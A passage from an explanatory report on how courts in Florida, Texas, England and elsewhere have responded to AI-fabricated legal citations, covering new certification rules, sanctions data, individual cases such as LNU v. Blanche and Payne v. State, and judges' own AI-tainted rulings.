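The first, dated 13 February, was the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*. It required anyone who had used generative AI on a filing to say so on the face of the document and to certify that they had independently verified all its factual assertions, legal authority and citations. The second, the Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026), also required disclosure, but in its prescribed statement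 the filer vouched for the citations and for any language, quotations, paraphrases or legal analysis that the AI had drafted. A lawyer who used AI for part of a motion but wrote the facts personally had to certify those facts in Seminole County, in the Eighteenth Circuit, while the statement prescribed in Volusia County, in the Seventh, did not mention them. Both chief judges allowed sanctions for omitting the statement, even if every citation was sound.

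In 2024, Florida's supreme court added a warning about generative AI to the comments on the bar's professional rules. The chief judge of the state's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit cited that change among her reasons for acting, but evidently did not think a comment was enough. She also cited a 2025 appeal decision for the point that judges should not have to comb through citations to find out whether the cases exist.

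On 28 May 2026 the state's highest court replaced all this with two documents, published together as *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). In the first, the seven justices unanimously amended Rule 2.515, which sets out what a person represents to the court by signing a filing. Signers now also represent that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". In the second, an administrative order, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork, and he barred courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements by any means. Judges may still warn people about AI and sanctions, and regulate how court staff use AI. Both took effect on 15 June. The justices had not consulted anyone on the text beforehand, but invited comments for 75 days after publishing it.

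The new text applies to every signer, whether or not they have a lawyer or used AI. It requires no disclosure, so no one has to decide which tools count as AI.

The clause on authorities is also stricter than an older clause of the same rule, under which signers represent that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The clause on authorities has no such qualification, so if it is read literally, a lawyer who checks every case and still misses a fake one has made a false representation. A judge does not have to impose a sanction for that, and must give the signer notice and a hearing before doing so. But the text does not require the finding of bad faith that Castel had to make in *Mata*. The possible penalties range from a reprimand to contempt and dismissal of the case.

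The rule is weaker than the local orders in another respect. The Eighteenth Circuit's certification covered invented facts, but the new clause leaves those to the older requirement of good grounds. "Accurately cited" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a wrong volume number or a misspelt case name, but Florida's judges will have to decide whether it also covers misrepresented authority, meaning a real case that does not support the argument.

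### Texas, California and New York

Four weeks later, on 26 June 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas published a similar proposal, *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). By signing a document, a lawyer or self-represented party would confirm that they had read it and checked its accuracy, in particular that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". A parallel rule for appeals would also cover citations to the record. In its comment, the court explains that AI prompted the change but that verification matters whether or not anyone used AI.

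The Texas text covers more kinds of misrepresented authority than Florida's because it includes the word "holdings", and a holding is what a court decided. The comment excludes disputes over how to interpret an existing case. A lawyer who attributes an invented ruling to a real case would therefore be in breach, while one who reads a real ruling too generously probably would not. Many misrepresented authorities fall between these two examples.

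A less conspicuous change in the Texas proposal may matter more. The existing rule forbids filings that are groundless and either brought in bad faith or brought to harass. Under the proposal, any one of these three faults would be enough, so a lawyer could breach the rule by filing a baseless argument in good faith after too little inquiry. But judges would have to keep any sanction proportionate, and they would have to try milder penalties before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt, or explain why milder ones would not work. They would still have to presume good faith, as the existing rule requires. Florida's new clause has no equivalent limits.

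The Supreme Court of Texas took comments on the rule until 1 September and expected it to take effect on 1 October. The court had listed no final approval among its orders by 22 September (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026), and Demir, writing in October or later, still called the rule a proposal.

Demir reports that in California, too, the State Bar has proposed amending its rule on candour to the tribunal to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. He does not say whether the duty would be in the rule itself or in a comment. The bar's ethics committee had earlier proposed only comments, which guide the reading of a rule. An explicit duty in the rule would be a bigger step, because it would give the bar's disciplinary lawyers a specific breach to charge.

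New York had adopted its rule, known as Part 161, by June 2026. Black summarised its two requirements: lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand what it can and cannot do, and must make sure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authority. The first resembles the duty of competence in the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, but applies to parties as well as lawyers. Connecticut's state judges went further on evidence. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reported that filers there must independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and may lose their case if they do not. Both states tie the duty to AI use, so a judge may have to establish that a filer used AI before applying the rule, which Florida's judges do not have to do.

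### *Ayinde* and the English approach

In England and Wales, professional bodies and senior judges dealt with the problem centrally, and individual judges did not issue competing orders. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, published guidance in January 2024 that accepted the use of AI tools but told barristers to verify the output.

In June 2025, the High Court decided two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, warned that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. Sharp also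 set out the court's powers over lawyers who put false material before it, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

English judges nevertheless did not start demanding certificates. Their October 2025 guidance, which the Civil Justice Council quoted, says there is no reason for lawyers to mention AI if they use it responsibly, although this depends on the context. Until the profession is used to the technology, judges may need to ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations. Singapore's courts similarly do not require court users to declare AI use in advance, but may ask them to declare that they have followed the courts' guidance.

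The Civil Justice Council decided in January 2025 to examine the question, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Its working group, under the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, published the interim report on 17 February 2026. Comments closed on 14 April (*CJC consultation cover sheet*, 2026).

The group proposed no new rule for statements of case (the documents in which each side sets out its claim or defence) or written legal arguments, provided that the document bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. A lawyer can take that responsibility even when software does most of the drafting. The group gave the example of Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority licensed the firm on the condition that named solicitors remain accountable.

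English rules require trial witness statements to be in the witness's own words as far as practicable. For these statements, the group proposed a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The Supreme Court of New South Wales already requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI did not generate their content. For written arguments, it requires anyone who used AI to prepare them to verify the citations.

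The distinction makes sense. A judge doesn't need to know where a citation came from, because anyone can look it up. But a court can't check what a witness would have said without a chatbot's help, and a smoother, more confident statement may mislead it without containing anything provably false. Disclosure is therefore most useful when the material is hard to check, but that also makes a false declaration hard to expose. The group acknowledged that AI-assisted statements could mislead if lawyers did not have to keep a record of the interview.

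The responses largely supported the group on lawyers' drafting. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reported a strong consensus that existing professional duties were sufficient. Weightmans, a law firm, took part in the consultation and welcomed the result on behalf of insurers, and lawyers have an interest in avoiding new obligations. On witness evidence, respondents worried about embellishment, although the group recognised that cross-examination and signed statements of truth already address some of that risk.

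The final report came out in late October 2026 with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The group kept its position on lawyers' documents and rejected a general duty to name the AI tools they use. It also decided not to require parties to ask permission to use AI, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). Witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The group stressed that the declaration concerns the result and not the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), so using software to transcribe an interview should be acceptable. But "influenced" is broad and could cover a witness who had discussed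 the events with a chatbot beforehand.

Expert witnesses would have to disclose more than other witnesses, because an expert may legitimately rely on AI as long as the other side can test the work. The Civil Justice Council cited a 2025 survey of 525 experts by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% had used AI in their expert witness work. The group also cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally submitted false information. Under the final recommendations, experts would declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the court and the opposing party to scrutinise it. So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that a judge had told experts to be open about their AI use within two weeks of the recommendations.

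The recommendations are not binding until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts, turns them into a practice direction. They also leave out self-represented litigants (called litigants in person in England), who were outside the working group's remit. Relying on professional responsibility cannot work for these litigants because they do not have a lawyer's professional duties. The group recommended that the Council and the rule committee urgently consider guidance for them, and Birss has separately suggested a strict page limit for outlining a claim. The rules in Florida and the Tenth Circuit apply to both self-represented litigants and lawyers, but someone who used a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer may struggle to do the checks they sign for.

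## Whether sanctions changed what lawyers file

The sole purpose of Rule 11 sanctions is deterrence, so the obvious way to test them is to check whether lawyers have filed fewer invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca*. That is hard to establish because federal courts do not have to report the sanctions they impose over AI, and most of the available figures come from a database that one man in Paris compiles. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argued that courts should have to report these sanctions, since judges cannot design sensible rules without knowing the size of the problem.

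### What the case counts include

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025, when he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and found hardly any data on hallucinations. He includes a decision if the court or tribunal discussed AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. This material is usually a fake citation, but false quotations and misrepresented cases also count. He also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use but the judge did not confirm it.

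The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them. Not every entry involves a sanction. Among the 50 newest entries in late January 2026, the judge gave a warning in 18 and ordered somebody to pay money in only four.

The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. By that date, Charlotin had logged 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth.

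Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. Most of these, 885, involved self-represented litigants, while 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 465.

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom. Lee (2026) announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it had reached 100 entries on 28 October. He provisionally attributed 64% of them to people or companies without a lawyer (including lawyers representing themselves) and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The rest were mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, so his total is not comparable with Charlotin's. In February 2025 he knew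 of two or three British cases and thought better technology would have largely solved the problem by now.

All these numbers are tiny compared with the number of lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared the roughly 955 American cases then in the database with about 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledged that the true number is almost certainly higher because some errors go undetected. A comparison with filings drafted with AI would be more useful, but nobody knows how many there are. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

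### Larger penalties, mostly at the top

In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote that sanctions for AI errors tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, a list of 19 American matters, describes a much heavier sanction that a federal court in Oregon imposed that December in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Three briefs had cited 15 non-existent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. The court fined one lawyer $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, a total of $15,500, and permanently dismissed the claims. It called the amended briefs a "coverup" because they dropped the fake citations but kept the statements of law that had rested on them.

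In March 2026 the court added $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees, bringing the total owed by two lawyers to $110,204.38, the largest American figure in Charlotin's data. About 86% of it was compensation, so the amount depended mainly on how much the opponents had spent. Bloomberg Government reported that lawyers had realized they could claim for time spent contesting AI-tainted filings. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

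The typical penalty has probably changed much less. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000, well within the range Dunst described.

Some judges have concluded that fines of that size do not work. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama wrote that reprimands and modest fines had proved insufficient. She disqualified three lawyers from their case and referred them to the State Bar. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' fees on appeal. The lawyers had refused to answer the court's questions about more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements. In June a Mississippi court found invented cases in both sides' filings in the same dispute and barred two of the lawyers from appearing in the district for two years.

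Licensing bodies have been slower. In April 2026, California's State Bar charged two lawyers over false AI-generated content and settled with a third, who accepted a suspension, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges, Third Agrees to License Suspension* (2026). That was almost two and a half years after Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill.

### What candour is worth

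*Fletcher v. Experian*, decided by the Fifth Circuit in February 2026, began as an appeal over sanctions. A court had ordered a Texas lawyer to pay about $33,000 for suing without enough investigation, and Heather Hersh, a colleague at his firm, wrote the reply brief challenging the order. The brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, most of them attached to real cases. When the Fifth Circuit asked for an explanation, Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the free case summaries on the sites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked directly, and then said it had merely helped her organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs.

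The court did not believe Hersh. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) fined her $2,500 after finding that AI had drafted much or all of the brief. Elrod added that the penalty would probably have been lower if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

The Ninth Circuit punished the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) far more heavily for evasion. At Mike Sethi's immigration firm in California, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and neither Sethi nor his colleague William Rounds normally checked their citations. One opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not point this out. Rounds noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland*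 and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real but largely failed to support the brief's points.

At the hearing Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court inferred that the two men had chosen the closest real names to hide where the errors came from. In June 2026 it fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that the sanctions were severe because the men had repeatedly lacked candour, and that an honest correction and an apology at the start might have led to a lighter sanction.

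They also said that an honest correction requires a lawyer who discovers a hallucination in a filing to tell the court and the other side at once, describe the kind of error, and disclose how it came about. Replacing a fake citation with a real one is not enough, because it doesn't retract the lawyer's earlier assurance that the first case existed. Sethi had swapped citations this way in another appeal, after the court had already ordered him to explain himself. This expectation is more specific than the old general duty to correct false statements, and it came three years after *Mata*.

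It is hard to tell how much honesty affects a penalty by comparing cases, because the number of fake citations and the judge's habits also vary. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming judge gave the lawyer who had drafted the motions credit for honesty but removed him from the case and fined him $3,000, more than Hersh paid. Judges' own explanations are better evidence, and in both *Fletcher* and *LNU* they wrote that honesty would or might have reduced the penalty.

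### Errors from tools built for lawyers

Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a clean 40-year record, was honest from the start in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). He was representing a man at public expense in an appeal against a drug sentence. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file containing his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI assistant that comes with the legal database Westlaw. A member of Howe's staff had uploaded the trial documents to it to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours.

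Howe's brief cited only real authorities in the problem passages, but it contained three invented quotations and misdescribed two earlier decisions. It described one of them as reversing an increase in a sentence that the court had actually upheld. The judges gave Howe credit for promptly admitting all this, but they still removed him, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent their opinion to the officials responsible for discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

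The court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal supplier sells the tool. The main evidence on such tools is a preregistered study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested products that search a legal database before answering. According to Demir's summary, the commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, including answers that cited a real source for a claim it did not support. Typical mistakes were misreading a decision, presenting one side's rejected argument as the court's ruling, and giving a lower court's decision the weight of a higher court's. The queries date from 2024, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that the tools may have improved since. In a separate study that Demir cites, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

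Most entries in Charlotin's data do not identify the tool. Of the 117 US lawyer entries that do, Vaquill found that about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers. A firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal database's assistant would still be exposed to these errors.

### Testing for deterrence

The rising number of cases does not prove that sanctions failed, because lawyers' use of AI was rising too. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and judges find invented citations in 10 of them. The next year, lawyers file 3,000 such briefs and judges find invented citations in 20. The number of cases has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 1% to 0.67%. News coverage that counted only the cases would make the problem look worse, even though the average user had become more careful.

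The real figures before 2026 do not fit this pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of lawyers using generative AI grew about one and a half times in Law360's surveys and a little more than doubled in 8am's. Entries involving US lawyers grew almost fifteenfold. Better detection must explain part of that jump, since Charlotin only began collecting in 2025 and judges had learned what to look for. Lawyers who already used AI may also have begun drafting more of their filings with it. But together these effects would have to be very large for filings to have improved despite a fifteenfold rise in entries.

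Self-represented litigants offer a rough comparison group. Judges can fine them or dismiss their cases, but they have no licence to lose and little reason to read a bar journal. If professional discipline were working well, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the cases. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn found 114 US lawyer cases and 160 self-represented ones in data downloaded in October 2025, so lawyers accounted for 42% of the two groups combined. Vaquill's figures from a year later put their share at 40%, after the number of cases in each group had grown about fivefold. The comparison gives no sign of a strong deterrent effect, though it could hide an improvement if lawyers' AI use had grown much faster than that of people without lawyers.

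Individual cases suggest the same thing. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that he cited a made-up precedent and promised that it would not happen again. He then cited more non-existent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", one justice wrote, as quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado federal court fined a lawyer and his firm in 2025 over a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, and fined them again in 2026 for misidentifying the court that issued a decision. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, including one whom judges had caught in four cases within 30 days.

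News stories about lawyers who reoffend after being sanctioned are weaker evidence than they seem, because a lawyer who pays a fine and then checks every citation doesn't make the news again. Most of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared only once, but many had not had much time to reoffend.

Sanctions can deter only lawyers who recognize the risk, so a larger fine in somebody else's case may have little effect on a lawyer who does not think the warning applies to him. Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, and Sethi and Rounds said their firm prohibited AI. Neither explanation excused the failure to read the cases.

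Resources probably also matter. Of the 129 firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, lawyers practising alone were less likely to use AI than those at large firms, so heavier use does not readily explain why they make up so much of the sample. But they have fewer colleagues to check a draft. Large firms may also be better at correcting an error before a judge writes about it, so the sample may understate their mistakes.

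A proper test would compare courts that raised their penalties with similar courts that did not, and would require counting the filings in each that involved AI. Without that, one can conclude only that the numbers kept rising until early 2026 despite three years of small fines and publicity.

### Whether the decline in 2026 is real

Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was "getting worse—not better". In Charlotin's later figures, the count peaked in the first quarter of 2026 and was 19% lower in the third.

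Late reporting exaggerates any recent fall in a database like this. Charlotin files each decision under the date when the court made it, but he may not hear of it for weeks or months, so the latest period is always the least complete. His four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for earlier years, but the database contained only 712 at the end of December 2025. Even allowing for that count being some days old, roughly 200 decisions, about a fifth of the 944, were still missing when the year ended.

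The third quarter of 2026 would need another 86 decisions to match the first. That is possible but looks unlikely, because few older decisions have been added to the database lately. When Demir consulted it in October, it held 1,264 decisions from 2026, some of which must have been from October. By late November, the total for the first three quarters was still 1,273. So the decline through September is probably at least partly real. The fourth-quarter figure, about two decisions a day compared with four in the third, is too recent to mean much.

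There are other reasons to be cautious about the fall. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December 2025, when he was adding five or six cases a day, that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Judges may also write less about fake citations now that they are no longer a novelty. And decisions can come many months after the filings they concern. In one Oregon appeal, the opposing lawyers pointed out fake citations in April 2025 and the court ruled on them in March 2026. If a change in lawyers' behaviour contributed to the fall, it may therefore have begun in 2025.

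Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". The experiment by Liu and colleagues at Princeton only partly supports this. ChatGPT's rate of fabricated citations fell steeply up to mid-2024 but had risen again by GPT-5.1. The researchers based their prompts on real filings that contained AI errors, and all eight models had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so the test is fairly realistic for people without a lawyer. The newer models also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases. If a model's error rate halves while it cites twice as many cases, each brief still contains as many fakes as before.

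However, GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, just before the peak, so the experiment cannot show what happened afterwards. Tests of newer models are scarce and measure slightly different things. In Topaz and colleagues' medical study, models released in 2026 still often gave titles that matched no paper when they had no web search. Demir's test of legal holdings included GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even Gemini, the most cautious of the text-generating models, often chose a holding when none was right. These three models were inexpensive and he ran them at low reasoning settings, so stronger models might well do better.

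This evidence suggests that models still invent sources when they answer without searching, and that the improvement is more likely to come from products that search a database and link to the results. Such products should eliminate citations to non-existent cases first, but they do less to prevent errors in describing real ones, as *Farris* shows.

### Real cases, wrong holdings

According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. The share may be growing. Elrod had noticed such a shift, writing that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases were now common. However, only 14 of the 50 newest entries in late January were recorded as misrepresenting a case or a rule of law, though that is a small sample and Charlotin may add such details later.

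The Ninth Circuit judges thought these errors might be more dangerous than invented cases in the long run, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. Even on a close reading, some are hard to tell from poor legal reasoning. For the same reason, Charlotin's count probably misses a larger share of misrepresented cases than of fake ones. A decline in his totals could partly reflect a shift toward errors that judges are less likely to spot.

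Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted five kinds of error in them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case decided, most of which were wrong. They tested several AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions. The table shows the proportion of each kind of error that two of these agents found (recall). The last row shows the proportion of their warnings that were right (precision).

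| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misrepresented | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Warnings that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Both agents did well at spotting fake cases and worse with misrepresented ones. Claude Code missed one misrepresentation in three. GPT-5 missed about one in six, but roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That proportion would probably be higher in practice, because the researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts from briefs, and most real briefs contain far fewer errors. Someone who keeps having to dismiss false alarms may stop taking the warnings seriously.

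Demir instead sent doubtful cases to a person. He paired Gemini with a "decision model", a type of AI that gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. He accepted Gemini's answer only when both models agreed, which halved the number of wrong citations. But a person had to review the remaining questions, including some that Gemini had answered correctly.

Lawyers have already relied on AI to check AI-generated text, with poor results. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts and then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had not read the enhanced version before filing it, and the court fined him $10,000.

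Some of the false alarms in the Princeton test came from gaps in CourtListener, the free collection of decisions. It had no record of 132 genuine citations in the test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and an older Gemini model flagged two-thirds. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can quickly check a flagged citation, but a self-represented litigant often cannot. In Canada, where a free national database covers nearly all recent decisions, a tribunal could tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

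## When judges' own rulings contained AI errors

In July 2025, two U.S. federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them, and both judges later confirmed that people working for them had used AI. Courts had developed sanctions and certification rules since *Mata*, but these apply to people who file documents, so it was unclear what should happen when the errors were in a judge's ruling.

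### Two withdrawn orders

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June 2025 in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. MeriTalk reported that the opinion's errors included quotations wrongly attributed to the defence. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him about the mistakes on 22 July, and he removed the opinion from public view.

On the same day, Mississippi's lawyers asked Henry Wingate, a federal judge in that state, to clarify his 20 July order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), an appeals court later found that the order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations who had never been parties to the case. The order also attributed four phrases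 to the law that do not appear in it, and relied on declarations from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist". Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October to ask whether AI had been used. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. His chambers banned such use, but he had announced the ban only verbally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said their chambers had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. The letters are dated a day apart and share whole sentences, so they are not fully independent accounts.

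Both judges then tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a better check than the certificates courts demand from lawyers, because staff can't print a case that isn't in Westlaw, and the judge can read the printed case to see whether it supports the point.

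### How candid the judges were

Neither judge at first made the prompt, full disclosure that the Ninth Circuit later demanded of lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*. In a footnote to his final opinion, Neals wrote that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention AI. Wingate replaced his order without explanation and gave the new one the same date. When the state asked him to restore the original to the record, he refused and called the errors "clerical".

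The judges wrote their letters about AI 13 weeks after the lawyers complained, and only because a senator had asked. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, admitted using ChatGPT about ten weeks after his opponents questioned the cases he had cited.

An appeals ruling has also undermined Wingate's explanation. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside the longer-lasting injunction he had since issued and ordered the case moved to another judge. It found that even his corrected order cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, which posting the wrong draft cannot explain. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. Wingate had told the Senate that the mistakes were not in his "core legal reasoning", but the appeals court found that he had also misread Supreme Court precedent. Two of the three appeals judges joined this criticism, while the third agreed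 with the outcome and said little more.

Wingate told the Senate that he had removed the first order from public view so that nobody would cite it. That worry is reasonable, given what happened when the legal databases loaded the fake *Varghese* decision. But Castel had addressed the same worry in *Mata* by publishing the fake decision with a watermark. The Fifth Circuit could read Wingate's original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and the court called itself "lucky".

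### The federal judiciary's interim guidance

On 31 July 2025, nine days after the two complaints, the federal judiciary sent all its judges and staff interim guidance on AI. A task force had already been working on it, so the timing was probably a coincidence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users remain accountable for their work and should independently verify everything a model produces. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. Courts may decide which tasks their approved tools can be used for.

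Following the advice on verification would have prevented both bad orders. But it was only advice, while some of the judges' colleagues at the time required signed certificates from lawyers.

The Administrative Office called the guidance temporary, but no permanent policy appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. In June, Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) cited Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, as saying that each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy.

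### What federal judges do with AI

Rodriguez also co-wrote the best survey of the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the team emailed a questionnaire to 502 of 1,738 federal judges, picked at random in the same proportion from each of four types of judge. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Weekly use was about three times as common among the law firm lawyers in Law360's 2026 survey.

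The judges had most often used Westlaw's AI research service (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). Only two judges said they used AI to draft documents for the court record, and two said they used it to make decisions. In a later question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, but 15 of them had already reported using one of the tools.

The low response rate, 22.3%, matters more than the sample size. The researchers calculated a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. Judges who use AI may have been more willing to respond, or less willing after the news about Neals and Wingate. If the 390 who did not reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who did, about 38% of the whole sample would have used it. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support conclusions about appeals courts.

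A third of the judges permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI in chambers. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. Judges applied these labels loosely. One who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use Westlaw's version for research, and another allowed AI for general information. A prohibition also depends on the judge knowing what the staff are doing. Neals had prohibited AI, and some respondents said they did not know whether their staff used it. Almost half said the court administration had offered them no training.

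One judge wrote that they would "have to give serious consideration to resigning" if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. No authority has held a judge to anything like that standard.

### *Payne v. State*

In Georgia, a ruling included fake cases because a prosecutor had drafted it. American trial judges often ask the winning side to write a proposed order, which the judge can edit and sign.

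Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to write the brief opposing Payne's request and the proposed order rejecting it. The trial court's September 2025 order contained at least nine citations to cases that do not exist or do not support the points they were cited for. When the Supreme Court of Georgia asked about the citations at a hearing in March 2026, Leslie said she did not believe they had been in her draft. Nine days later she admitted that she had used AI and had not checked the citations.

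In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), decided on 5 May, the justices suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and ordered her to take 12 extra hours of training. They also admonished her office, over the objection of two justices who thought the district attorney had already done enough. They set aside the trial court's order and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyers may draft. Payne's appeal has to wait for the new order.

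The court gave trial judges only one sentence of advice, "strongly" encouraging them to review proposed orders carefully because lawyers may have used AI to prepare them. In a footnote, the court left open the possibility of action by Georgia's Judicial Qualifications Commission, which disciplines the state's judges.

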